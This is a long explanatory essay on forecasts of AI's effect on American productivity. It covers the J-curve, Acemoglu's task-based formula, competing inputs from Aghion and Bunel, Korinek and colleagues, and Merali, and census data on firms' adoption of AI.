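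Gordon, the best-known pessimist about American productivity, has erred towards optimism as well as gloom. Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, predicted that productivity in private business outside farming would grow by 2.05% a year from 2007 to 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth at 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and 2.3% since then, an average of about 1.8%. With a year left, the forecast is almost certainly too high.

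### Why the gains came late

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation of the Solow paradox in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), before the boom began. American factories started installing electric motors in the 1880s, but they made large productivity gains only 30 or 40 years later.

A steam-powered factory had one big engine, because small steam engines waste fuel. The engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, so owners built cramped mills several storeys high. When electricity arrived, most owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else alone. This saved some fuel but changed little about the work.

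Unlike steam engines, electric motors work well at any size, so each machine could have its own and stand wherever the work required. Factories could then spread out on one floor, with machines in the order that materials passed through them, which made assembly lines possible. According to Brynjolfsson's account of David's findings, productivity in the rebuilt factories at least doubled. But managers took about a generation to see the possibility, and owners were reluctant to abandon buildings that still worked.

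In their talk, Krugman recalled that around 1997 and 1998 economists were all saying that David had been right. (His own Red Herring article from June 1998 says nothing of the kind.)

David's history explains why real gains arrive late. Measured gains can arrive even later because of how statisticians account for investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, examined the contrast between impressive new technology and weak productivity figures, and later developed an explanation they call the productivity J-curve. To use a general-purpose technology well, a firm has to train its staff and redesign how they work. This is an investment, like a new building, because it helps the firm produce more for years. But statisticians count the building as output and mostly ignore the redesign, while still counting the hours people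 spend on it.

Suppose a bakery turns 40 hours of work a week into 200 loaves. For a year, its staff spend four of those hours each week reorganising the bakery, and an hour of reorganising is worth as much as an hour of baking. Afterwards the same staff bake 240 loaves a week.

| | Loaves a week | Measured output per hour | Output per hour if reorganising counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
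| Year of reorganising | 180 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| After | 240 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%, while actual productivity stays level and then rises by 20%. On a graph, the measured figures roughly form a J.

A second error affects TFP, which accounts for capital as well as hours. The bakery spent about 200 hours over the year on reorganising, the equivalent of 1,000 loaves. If it had put the same resources into an oven, statisticians would have recorded the oven as capital and credited it with some of the later output, say five loaves a week. The new routine is also capital, but statisticians don't record it, so they count those five loaves as TFP growth. Measured TFP ends up 20% higher than at the start, although the true gain is 17.5%.

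Syverson writes for the Economic Innovation Group that, with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade, and the total error could exceed 10% of productivity. But the J-curve can excuse almost any disappointing figure. Syverson says that even if growth stayed slow while AI was widely used, that would not show AI was having no effect. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is less sure that a J-curve explains AI's absence from the national data. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying "Maybe not." One way to check is to look for the hidden investment directly, for instance by counting the hours firms spend on training and redesign. If they spend few, the J-curve can't explain weak figures.

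### The bet on the 2020s

Gordon and Brynjolfsson bet $400, registered on the website Long Bets, on whether American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson thought it would, because AI affects almost every industry and speeds up discovery, though he warned that the gains would take time to appear. He has since co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and he told Krugman that he advises managers partly to improve his odds of winning.

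Brynjolfsson is well ahead in his bet with Gordon. Productivity grew by 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Gordon would win only if growth averaged less than about 0.8% a year from then until the end of 2029, slower than in the 2010s, when it was at a record low. In August 2026 the 14 people who had forecast the outcome on Metaculus' *Long Bets series* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance. That looks low, even allowing for a recession or revisions to the data.

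If underlying growth in the 2010s was 1.9%, as Gordon and Sayed calculate, Brynjolfsson could win with no help from AI or any other new technology. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI, as they write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. Daniel Rock, who helped develop the J-curve and expects Brynjolfsson to win, agrees that generative AI is too new to have affected the national figures. He credits the machine learning of the 2010s instead, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

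### Technologies that stayed minor

Computers and electricity are famous because they mattered, so they are a poor sample of new technologies. Krugman's 1998 article describes a better one, a list of 100 innovations that the futurist Herman Kahn published in 1967 and considered very likely by 2000. Kahn was right about home computers, pocket phones and video recorders. But by Krugman's count only about a third of the 100 had arrived, mostly in information processing. Housecleaning robots, undersea cities and radical new sources of power had not arrived, and neither had the 30-hour week and 13 weeks of annual holiday that Kahn expected this progress to bring.

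Most of these inventions never worked well enough to sell, but Concorde did work. Britain and France spent heavily on the supersonic airliner, which crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time. Airlines around the world reserved dozens before it entered service in 1976, but only British Airways and Air France ended up flying it, with 14 aircraft between them, and they retired it in 2003. It burned so much fuel that most passengers couldn't afford a ticket, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Although engineers had solved the hard technical problem, air travel went on much as before.

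AI already has far more uses than Concorde ever did, which makes the comparison with electricity more reasonable, but people often infer too much from it. Electricity and computers had little visible effect on productivity in their early years, but so did the technologies that failed. We can therefore infer almost nothing from weak early figures about whether AI will stay minor or lead to a boom.

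We also can't tell from history how large a boom would be. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) thinks people rely too much on electrification and should give equal weight to two other episodes. One is the great boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies. The other is the computer boom, which ended disappointingly soon. If AI followed the computer's path, productivity growth would rise by a percentage point or more for about a decade and then fall back. That would be a large gain, but not the permanent acceleration some optimists expect.

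The length of the delay is just as uncertain. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that AI should pay off much faster than electricity, because people can use it without special equipment or skills. That removes one obstacle, but firms still have to reorganise, which took factory owners a long time. AI may be able to help managers redesign a business, which electric motors and office computers could not do. If so, the earlier delays are a poor guide to how long this one will last.

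## How do economists calculate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity in ten years?

Most economists who publish a figure for how much AI will add to productivity build it up from individual tasks, because they can't work it out from the effects of electricity and computers. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) multiplied four numbers and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula and got results ten or even twenty times as large. The formula can be worked through by hand, so it is easy to see where they disagree.

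### From one task to the whole economy

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes slightly cheaper to do, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of GDP. If drafting legal documents makes up 1% of GDP and AI makes it 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. With many tasks, the gains add up:

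growth in TFP = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*c*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the first task's share of GDP, *c*₁ is the proportional saving on it, and so on through all *n* tasks.

GDP can be thought of as everything that people produce, valued at its price. If legal drafting makes up 1% of GDP and the same solicitors can draft 20% more documents, GDP rises by 0.2%. Some solicitors may then move to other work, and prices will shift. But in a competitive economy a worker adds about as much value in one job as in the next best one, because otherwise another employer would already have hired them away. Small moves between jobs therefore add almost nothing to GDP, and economists can ignore them as long as the change in productivity is small.

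Acemoglu uses one average saving for all the tasks that AI affects, so the long sum becomes a single multiplication of their share of GDP by that saving. He then splits each of those two numbers in two:

TFP gain = exposed share of the economy × part of that worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

### Where the four numbers came from

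| Input | Value | Source | AI that the source assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy in exposed tasks | 20% | Eloundou and colleagues, 2024 | Language models and image recognition, plus software that developers might build on them |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, 2024 | Computer vision only |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | Average of Noy and Zhang, 2023, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023 | ChatGPT-3.5, and a customer service assistant tested in 2020–2021 |
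| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | American national accounts, 2018–2022 | None |

O*NET, an American database, divides occupations into 19,265 tasks. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if its rating was above one half. He grouped the tasks by occupation and weighted each occupation by its total wages, which gave an exposed share of 20%.

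A firm won't automate an exposed task if the system costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that automation would save money on 23% of the tasks that computer vision could do, such as visually inspecting goods. Acemoglu applied their figure to every exposed task, including writing and programming, because he had no equivalent for other kinds of AI. He acknowledged that this was "not an innocuous step". Using that figure, he calculated that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy within ten years.

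Acemoglu based the cost saving on two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave professionals writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer service company where staff resolved problems about 14% faster when software suggested replies. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a JavaScript task 56% faster, because he thought such a well-defined task had no direct equivalent in other work. Including it would have raised his result to 0.89%.

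The last input, labour's share of costs, is needed because AI saves on labour, while offices and equipment cost as much as before. If labour is 53.5% of costs, a 27% saving on labour cuts total costs by 14.4%. The 0.71% often quoted as Acemoglu's forecast matches a labour share of 57%, which Aghion and Bunel (2024) attribute to him in *AI and Growth*.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high. Fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and he cites work on the productivity J-curve in which the gains from digital technology take 20 years or more to arrive. He did not adjust his estimate for the low investment or the delay.

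### Hard tasks

Acemoglu did adjust it for a third, which is that the experiments had tested mostly easy-to-learn tasks. He defines these as tasks where anyone can see whether the result is good and a simple rule connects what you do to how well it turns out, as in boiling an egg. Hard-to-learn tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, depend heavily on context and often have no clear measure of success, so an AI model can only imitate people who do them.

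Acemoglu and his research assistant sorted the 4,089 exposed tasks partly by their verbs. "Transcribe" and "grade" suggested an easy task, for example, and "advise" and "hire" a hard one. They classified 500 tasks by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. Easy tasks came to 3.3% of GDP and hard ones to 1.3%. For the hard tasks he assumed a labour cost saving of 7%, half of what the customer service study had found, or 3.7% of total costs:

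(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

Acemoglu says the 7% is a guess, but it makes little difference to the result. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the result would be 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the result would be back at 0.66%. The distinction between easy and hard tasks is central to his case against large forecasts, but in his formula it can change the result by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

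### From TFP to GDP

When firms become more productive, they usually invest more, and the new equipment raises output further:

growth in GDP = growth in TFP + capital's share of income × growth in the capital stock

Acemoglu first assumes that capital grows in step with GDP. With capital's share at 43%, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by 0.57, or about 1.75 times as large. His TFP estimates of 0.66% and 0.53% therefore become GDP gains of 1.16% and 0.93%. In a fuller model, where automation requires more machines, GDP rises by 1.4% to 1.56%. The number of workers stays fixed in both cases, so labour productivity rises by the same amounts as GDP. He adds that the extra investment comes out of consumption, so people gain less than the full increase in GDP.

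Economists can also work backwards through the formula to test a larger forecast. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, or about 15% over ten years. That would require TFP to rise by roughly 8.6%. At Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, firms would have to use AI on about 60% of the economy instead of 4.6%. Anyone who believes the larger forecast has to expect far wider use, far bigger savings, or gains that the formula omits.

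### The same formula with a result ten times as large

Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but chose their own inputs from the research. The right-hand column of this table shows what his 0.66% becomes with a single input changed to theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
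| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | – |

The exposed share is the largest source of disagreement. It triples from the lower estimate to the higher one, while the share worth automating roughly doubles and the cost saving grows by half. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for the formula, shows the same differences. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the exposed share accounts for 47% of the gap and the share worth automating for 33%. Experiments on how much time AI saves get most of the attention, but the cost saving based on them accounts for only about a sixth.

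Aghion and Bunel's 60% is the input that matters most, but its basis is weak. They took it from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its separate tasks. Two studies that rated separate tasks found about 19% and 20%. Aghion and Bunel also concede that the 60% is not a share of GDP, though they expect the GDP share to be similar.

Acemoglu's 20% exposure figure is also doubtful, because Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, got 40% from the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five categories, and in the middle one AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. For convenience, they also gave each category a score, which was 0.5 for the middle one. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly half the task, so he left the whole category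 out. Arnon's reading follows the original definitions and looks right. With 40% exposed and everything else unchanged, Acemoglu's formula gives a ten-year productivity gain of 1.3%.

Aghion and Bunel have a better argument about profitability. They read the 23% as the share worth automating at the prices of the time, so using it for a decade assumes that AI will get no cheaper. They cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which would raise the share to about half within ten years. Acemoglu replies that firms also pay for programmers and data. He considers even a 10% yearly fall in total costs aggressive, and finds that it would raise the TFP gain only to about 0.9%. He is right that cheaper computing doesn't reduce a project's total cost by the same proportion, but assuming no fall at all is harder to defend.

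Economists multiply the inputs together, so moderate disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the result. Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth with the lowest values in the research, and 1.24 with the highest.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic's research institute published another set of inputs in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes three possible economies at the start of 2030 and compares each with an economy without AI. It sets labour's share of income at 60%.

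| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving when they do, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same saving as a percentage | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP over six years | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

Multiplying the inputs for the substantial scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3.2%, close to the full model's 3.1%. The definitions differ slightly from Acemoglu's. His second input is the share of tasks worth automating, while Korinek and colleagues estimate how many individual contract reviews, for example, people actually do with AI. Their modest scenario is close to his forecast, except that the gain arrives in six years instead of ten.

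The extreme gain is about twenty times the modest one because the share of affected tasks is 2.5 times as high, use is three times as high, and the saving is 2.7 times as high. The authors call the scenarios illustrations, not predictions, and give no probabilities for them, so the 13.4% is not Anthropic's forecast. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model, which produced a median GDP gain of 8.6%. This result reflects what the public expects and is not evidence that the substantial scenario will happen.

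GDP grows much more than TFP in these scenarios because automating work takes a lot of capital, such as data centres. If investors supply capital less readily than the authors assume, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%, and if they supply it without limit, the gain rises to 43%. A large gain in productivity also may not raise most people's pay. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

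### Penn Wharton and the OECD

Arnon's own estimate, for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, is that AI will raise TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055. He keeps Acemoglu's 23% but starts with twice the exposure and lets the labour cost saving grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades as the technology improves. The forecast for 2035 is still small because he adds a fifth input, the share of profitable uses that firms have adopted so far. He bases it on computers, the internet and cloud computing, which 40% to 50% of workers were using after ten years. This delay, which Acemoglu's formula doesn't include, means that part of the effect of Arnon's higher exposure appears only after 2035. The yearly boost peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades.

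A team at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does a similar calculation for each industry. It multiplies the gain per task by the industry's exposure and by the share of firms likely to adopt AI. The team's estimates have risen. In 2024, *Miracle or Myth?* estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, put the figure at up to 0.9 points for the United States. The team assumes a gain of 30% per task, close to Acemoglu's 27%, so the difference between its estimates and his must come mainly from exposure and adoption.

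Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed of the G7 countries, depending on how fast firms adopt it. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) uses an estimate from this team to calculate that AI would make the American economy 13% larger after ten years, a difference of $4.16 trillion. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of about 1% over the same period.

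On a single scale, the estimates look like this.

| Estimate | Extra TFP growth a year, in percentage points | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, with hard tasks | 0.05 | 10 years |
| Acemoglu, main estimate | 0.07 | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.12 | 6 years |
| Arnon | about 0.15 | to 2035 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 | 6 years |
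| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 10 years |
| Filippucci and colleagues | up to 0.9 | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.10 | 6 years |

The information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year, so Aghion and Bunel's forecast amounts to a repeat of that boom, and Acemoglu's to a tenth of it. Totals and yearly rates are easy to confuse. Korinek and colleagues group Arnon's Penn Wharton estimate with forecasts of roughly 1.5 points a year, but its 1.5% is the total by 2035.

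Some economists start from investment rather than tasks. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London looks at what firms spend on software, data and related research, and how much that spending has added to growth in the past. He estimates that AI will add as much as one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in America and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to a talk summary published by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery. His American figure is well above Acemoglu's, which suggests that the low estimate depends on the method used.

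### When the changes are large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, and critics object that AI may bring large ones. The resulting errors can make the estimate too low or too high. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in the *Supplemental Appendix* to their 2026 paper, point out that someone who needs 40% less time for a task can do 67% more of it, because 1 / (1 − 0.4) is 1.67. Acemoglu counts this as a 40% gain. The two figures are nearly the same for small time savings, but his method understates the gain from large ones. Measuring both of his experiments in logarithms, as the theorem strictly requires, would raise his result from 0.66% to about 0.8%.

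The opposite error arises because people don't want unlimited amounts of whatever has become cheap. If AI halves the cost of drafting contracts, firms will order more contracts, but probably not twice as many, so drafting shrinks as a share of the economy and further savings on it add less to overall productivity. Economists who build models around bottleneck tasks give this effect a much larger role. Korinek and colleagues include it in their full model, where it lowers the TFP gain in the extreme scenario from 14.4% to 13.4%. The objection is right in principle, but neither correction is nearly large enough to explain a tenfold gap between forecasts.

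### New products, new ways of working and research

The more serious objection is that Acemoglu's calculation covers only savings on work that people already do. Suppose that translation makes up 0.1% of GDP and AI makes it free. The formula then gives a gain of 0.1%, even if thousands of small firms start selling abroad because they can now write to foreign customers. Acemoglu's model allows for new products and tasks, including new ways of organising production, but he leaves their benefits out of the estimate. An economist applying the same method to electric motors in 1900 would have counted the fuel they saved but not the later gains from assembly lines.

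Acemoglu says he leaves out new tasks because they are even harder to quantify than the other inputs, and because some, such as making deepfakes or addictive social media, will do harm. He cites an experiment in which students would pay about $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others used it, but would also pay about $19 a month for everyone they knew, themselves included, to be off it. From this he calculates, very speculatively, that harmful uses of AI could add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. The example is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of welfare, but it doesn't support a forecast that GDP will change little, because the 2% is larger than any of his estimates of AI's effect on GDP.

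He leaves out faster scientific research because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, and say their estimate may therefore be too low. They also note that an AI system may propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. Korinek and colleagues treat research separately and find a surprisingly small effect. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to build up. They call this a lower bound because their model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own improvement. Ignoring research is therefore defensible in a forecast to 2034, but could be a very large mistake in a forecast to 2050.

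### Why Acemoglu has kept his number

In June 2026, Acemoglu gave Fortune almost the same forecast he had made in 2024. He expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade and a GDP gain of 1% to 1.5%, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks in the near term, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

He mainly argues that automation pays only if the machine is much cheaper or better than the person, because the cost of fitting it into a business can cancel out a small advantage. He also repeated that most studies test easy, well-defined tasks. He thinks larger gains would come from AI that lets people offer things they couldn't before, as podcasts expanded the demand for news, but he doesn't think the leading companies are aiming for that.

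He may be right that huge gains, like those in the extreme scenario, would need something close to artificial general intelligence. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% doesn't need it. Their figure requires firms to use AI on 30% of the economy and save 40% of the labour cost there, which they could do with an assistant that made office staff much faster without replacing any of them.

Experiments have tested mostly easy tasks, but that can't justify so low a number either, because accounting for it lowers his estimate only from 0.66% to 0.53%. The forecast is small mainly because he expects AI to affect only about 5% of the economy's tasks. In his paper, that share depends on an estimate of when it is profitable to install machines that recognise images, and he cited no newer study for it in the interview.

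## Which assumptions behind the small forecasts have events overtaken?

The small forecasts depend on studies of AI systems that few people would now choose to use, such as ChatGPT-3.5. Newer inputs raise one forecast's ten-year productivity gain from under 1% to several per cent. But some of those inputs are guesses, and the most striking new estimate, a gain of 20%, is so large partly because it uses a different formula.

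### The share of tasks AI can do

In an interview for Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), Acemoglu called his estimate that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI a "timeless prediction", because the ratings behind it included no date by which AI would do the tasks. Before seeing any data, he had guessed that the share would not be massive. Much work in transport, manufacturing and mining involves handling physical objects, and he didn't expect AI to improve that work soon.

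He has been right about physical work so far. AI has become much better at office tasks, but most of those probably counted as exposed already, so the improvement doesn't raise the exposed share. The better reason to doubt the 20% is that Arnon found the same ratings, read correctly, give 40%, which doubles the forecast to 1.3%. That mistake was already there in 2024, so events have not overtaken this assumption.

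Some sceptics think even 20% may be too high. *Russell's Teapot*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites Anthropic's data on how people use its models. The tasks of about 40% of American occupations hardly appear in the data, and in another 29% AI performs at most 15% of the tasks. The essay concludes that two-thirds of occupations will remain largely unaffected. But these data cover only what people do with AI now, and AI can be easily capable of a task that nobody in the occupation has tried giving it.

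### The saving on each task

Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that he left out the GitHub Copilot experiment because he didn't expect such large savings on tasks that can have more than one right answer, such as summarising a text.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested work of that kind. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Each person was randomly assigned one of 13 language models or no AI. Each task paid $15, or $30 if an expert grader gave the work at least five out of seven.

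People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Newer models also saved more time, with people taking about 8% less time on a task for each year later that a model came out.

Someone who does 81% more work per hour needs 45% less time for each task, since 1 − 1/1.81 is 0.45. Using 45% instead of 27% raises Acemoglu's forecast to 1.1%. But the 45% may be too high, because an average of earnings per minute gives extra weight to people who finish very quickly. Merali also reports that tasks took about 25 minutes without AI and about 26 minutes across all participants, which is hard to reconcile with AI nearly halving the typical time.

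The experiment's tasks were also short and self-contained, a version of the problem Acemoglu saw in the earlier experiments. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. But participants had only a text chatbot, so this result is little evidence of how the agents of 2026 would perform.

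On analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 when working alone. People using those models made good drafts worse and scored about 4.3, no better than people using weak models. If the same happens in offices, firms will get much less from better models than they would expect from the models' own scores.

Experiments of this kind also don't count any time that colleagues later spend fixing the work. INET cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which workers reported losing eight hours a week to cleaning up AI output. The survey comes from a vendor and relies on workers' own estimates, but the lost time is real, and nobody has subtracted it from the 27% or the 45%.

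### Where the 20% comes from

Merali put these results into Acemoglu's formula. The starting point is a worker who is 1.813 times as productive with AI as without it. If task times keep falling by 8% a year, that worker is 1.813 / 0.92^5 = 2.751 times as productive after five years, a gain of 175.1%. Merali uses this midpoint to represent the whole decade:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or about 20%

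The first number is Acemoglu's exposed share, and the last is his figure for labour's share of costs. The result is about 30 times his, but better AI explains only a small part of the difference. Merali drops the 23% factor for tasks worth automating, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. Merali also uses the productivity gain where Acemoglu used the cost saving. A worker who is 175% more productive needs 64% less time to do the same work, and no cost can fall by more than 100%.

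| Version of the calculation | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| With a cost saving of 64% instead of a productivity gain of 175% | 7.2% |
| With Acemoglu's 23% put back | 4.6% |
| With both changes | 1.7% |
| Acemoglu's own inputs, with the same labour share | 0.7% |

On equal terms, then, the new evidence makes Acemoglu's forecast about two and a half times as large.

The 1.7% could be too low or too high. Hulten's theorem strictly requires logarithms, which would give 2.6%. The ten-year total should also depend on how much time AI saves in the tenth year, not the fifth, which would raise it further. But when estimating the yearly trend, Merali assigned people without AI a release date of November 2022. The 8% may therefore partly measure the benefit of having any AI at all, which the starting figure of 81% already includes.

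Dropping the 23% is reasonable for a consultant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a report. Dropping it for the whole economy, however, assumes that every firm will use AI for every exposed task within the decade, and no earlier technology has spread so completely so quickly.

### The share worth automating as prices fall

The 23% figure that Merali dropped came from a study of computer vision and was based on constant prices. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. If prices fell in proportion, computing that cost $100 in 2024 would cost $11 two years later. With the 22% yearly fall that Aghion and Bunel assumed, it would cost $61.

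In 2024, Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, said his team had found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. If that cost was all computing, a threefold improvement a year would eliminate the difference in about 20 months.

Cheaper models usually aren't enough to make AI pay. Firms also have to organise their data, connect AI to their systems and check the results. Covello said in May 2026 that companies were often putting agents on data that wasn't ready for them. Firms also tend to spend the savings on stronger models, such as the agents with budgets of up to $150 a project in the Remote Labor Index. Even Joseph Briggs, the Goldman Sachs economist who argued in 2024 for a productivity gain of 9%, was "very sympathetic" to the argument that many uses might not pay within ten years.

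The assumption of constant prices has failed, but no one knows what number should replace the 23%. Aghion and Bunel's 50% is a guess about the effect of cheaper computing, though it seems better than the 23%, which is a figure for installing cameras.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

The official American figures come from a Census Bureau survey that asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) gives the earlier results, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the later ones.

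| When | What the survey asked about | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| September–October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

Most of the jump in late 2025 reflects the broader wording of the survey question, so the figures from before and after that change don't form a single trend. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order required the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

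Most American businesses are tiny, so the share of businesses using AI understates the share of people who work at one that does. Willison calculated from the October data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that the 18% of firms that used AI last winter employed 32% of workers.

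Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the census with two sources that report much higher figures. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations used it regularly. The census is the better guide to the whole economy, because Ramp's data cover only its own sample of businesses and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

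Even the census figures are rising faster than forecasters assumed. Goldman Sachs noted in 2023 that productivity booms have tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted it, according to Cunningham's compendium. At the past year's pace, half of American businesses would be using AI around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. Arnon assumed that 40% to 50% of workers would use AI after ten years, but about 41% of people were already using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

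Businesses used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they predicted that the share using it would grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government study described by TechInformed. More recently, they have slightly underestimated adoption. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, the actual share was above 23%.

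The sceptics' best point about adoption is that these figures count users without measuring how much each one uses AI. A business that used a chatbot once in two weeks, to draft an advertisement, counts the same as one that runs its whole customer service on AI. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that the executives surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Arnon's assumption about adoption is therefore out of date if it refers to people who have started using AI, but not if it refers to firms using AI wherever it is profitable.

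Faster adoption doesn't raise Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66%, because his formula includes no delay in adoption. It only weakens one of his reasons for thinking the estimate was too high.

### Assuming that AI stops improving

Acemoglu's formula also leaves out progress in AI. It applies the savings from experiments with early systems to the whole decade, as if firms would still be using ChatGPT-3.5 in 2034. Other forecasters have reused his method. According to Cunningham's compendium, one forecast applied it to the euro area, and an IMF team's forecast for Europe used Acemoglu's own figures of 23% and 27%. The IMF team limited its forecast to five years because it thought the method could not capture AI's longer-term effects. Arnon let the cost saving grow but kept the 23%. Because several of these forecasts share inputs, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

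When Goldman Sachs asked Acemoglu whether AI would improve and get cheaper, he answered "Absolutely", but he doubted that more data and more chips would bring this about quickly. He said that twice as much text from Reddit might make a model better at casual conversation without helping it solve a customer's problem with a video service. He also thought that AI might revolutionise science in 20 or 30 years, with people still directing the work.

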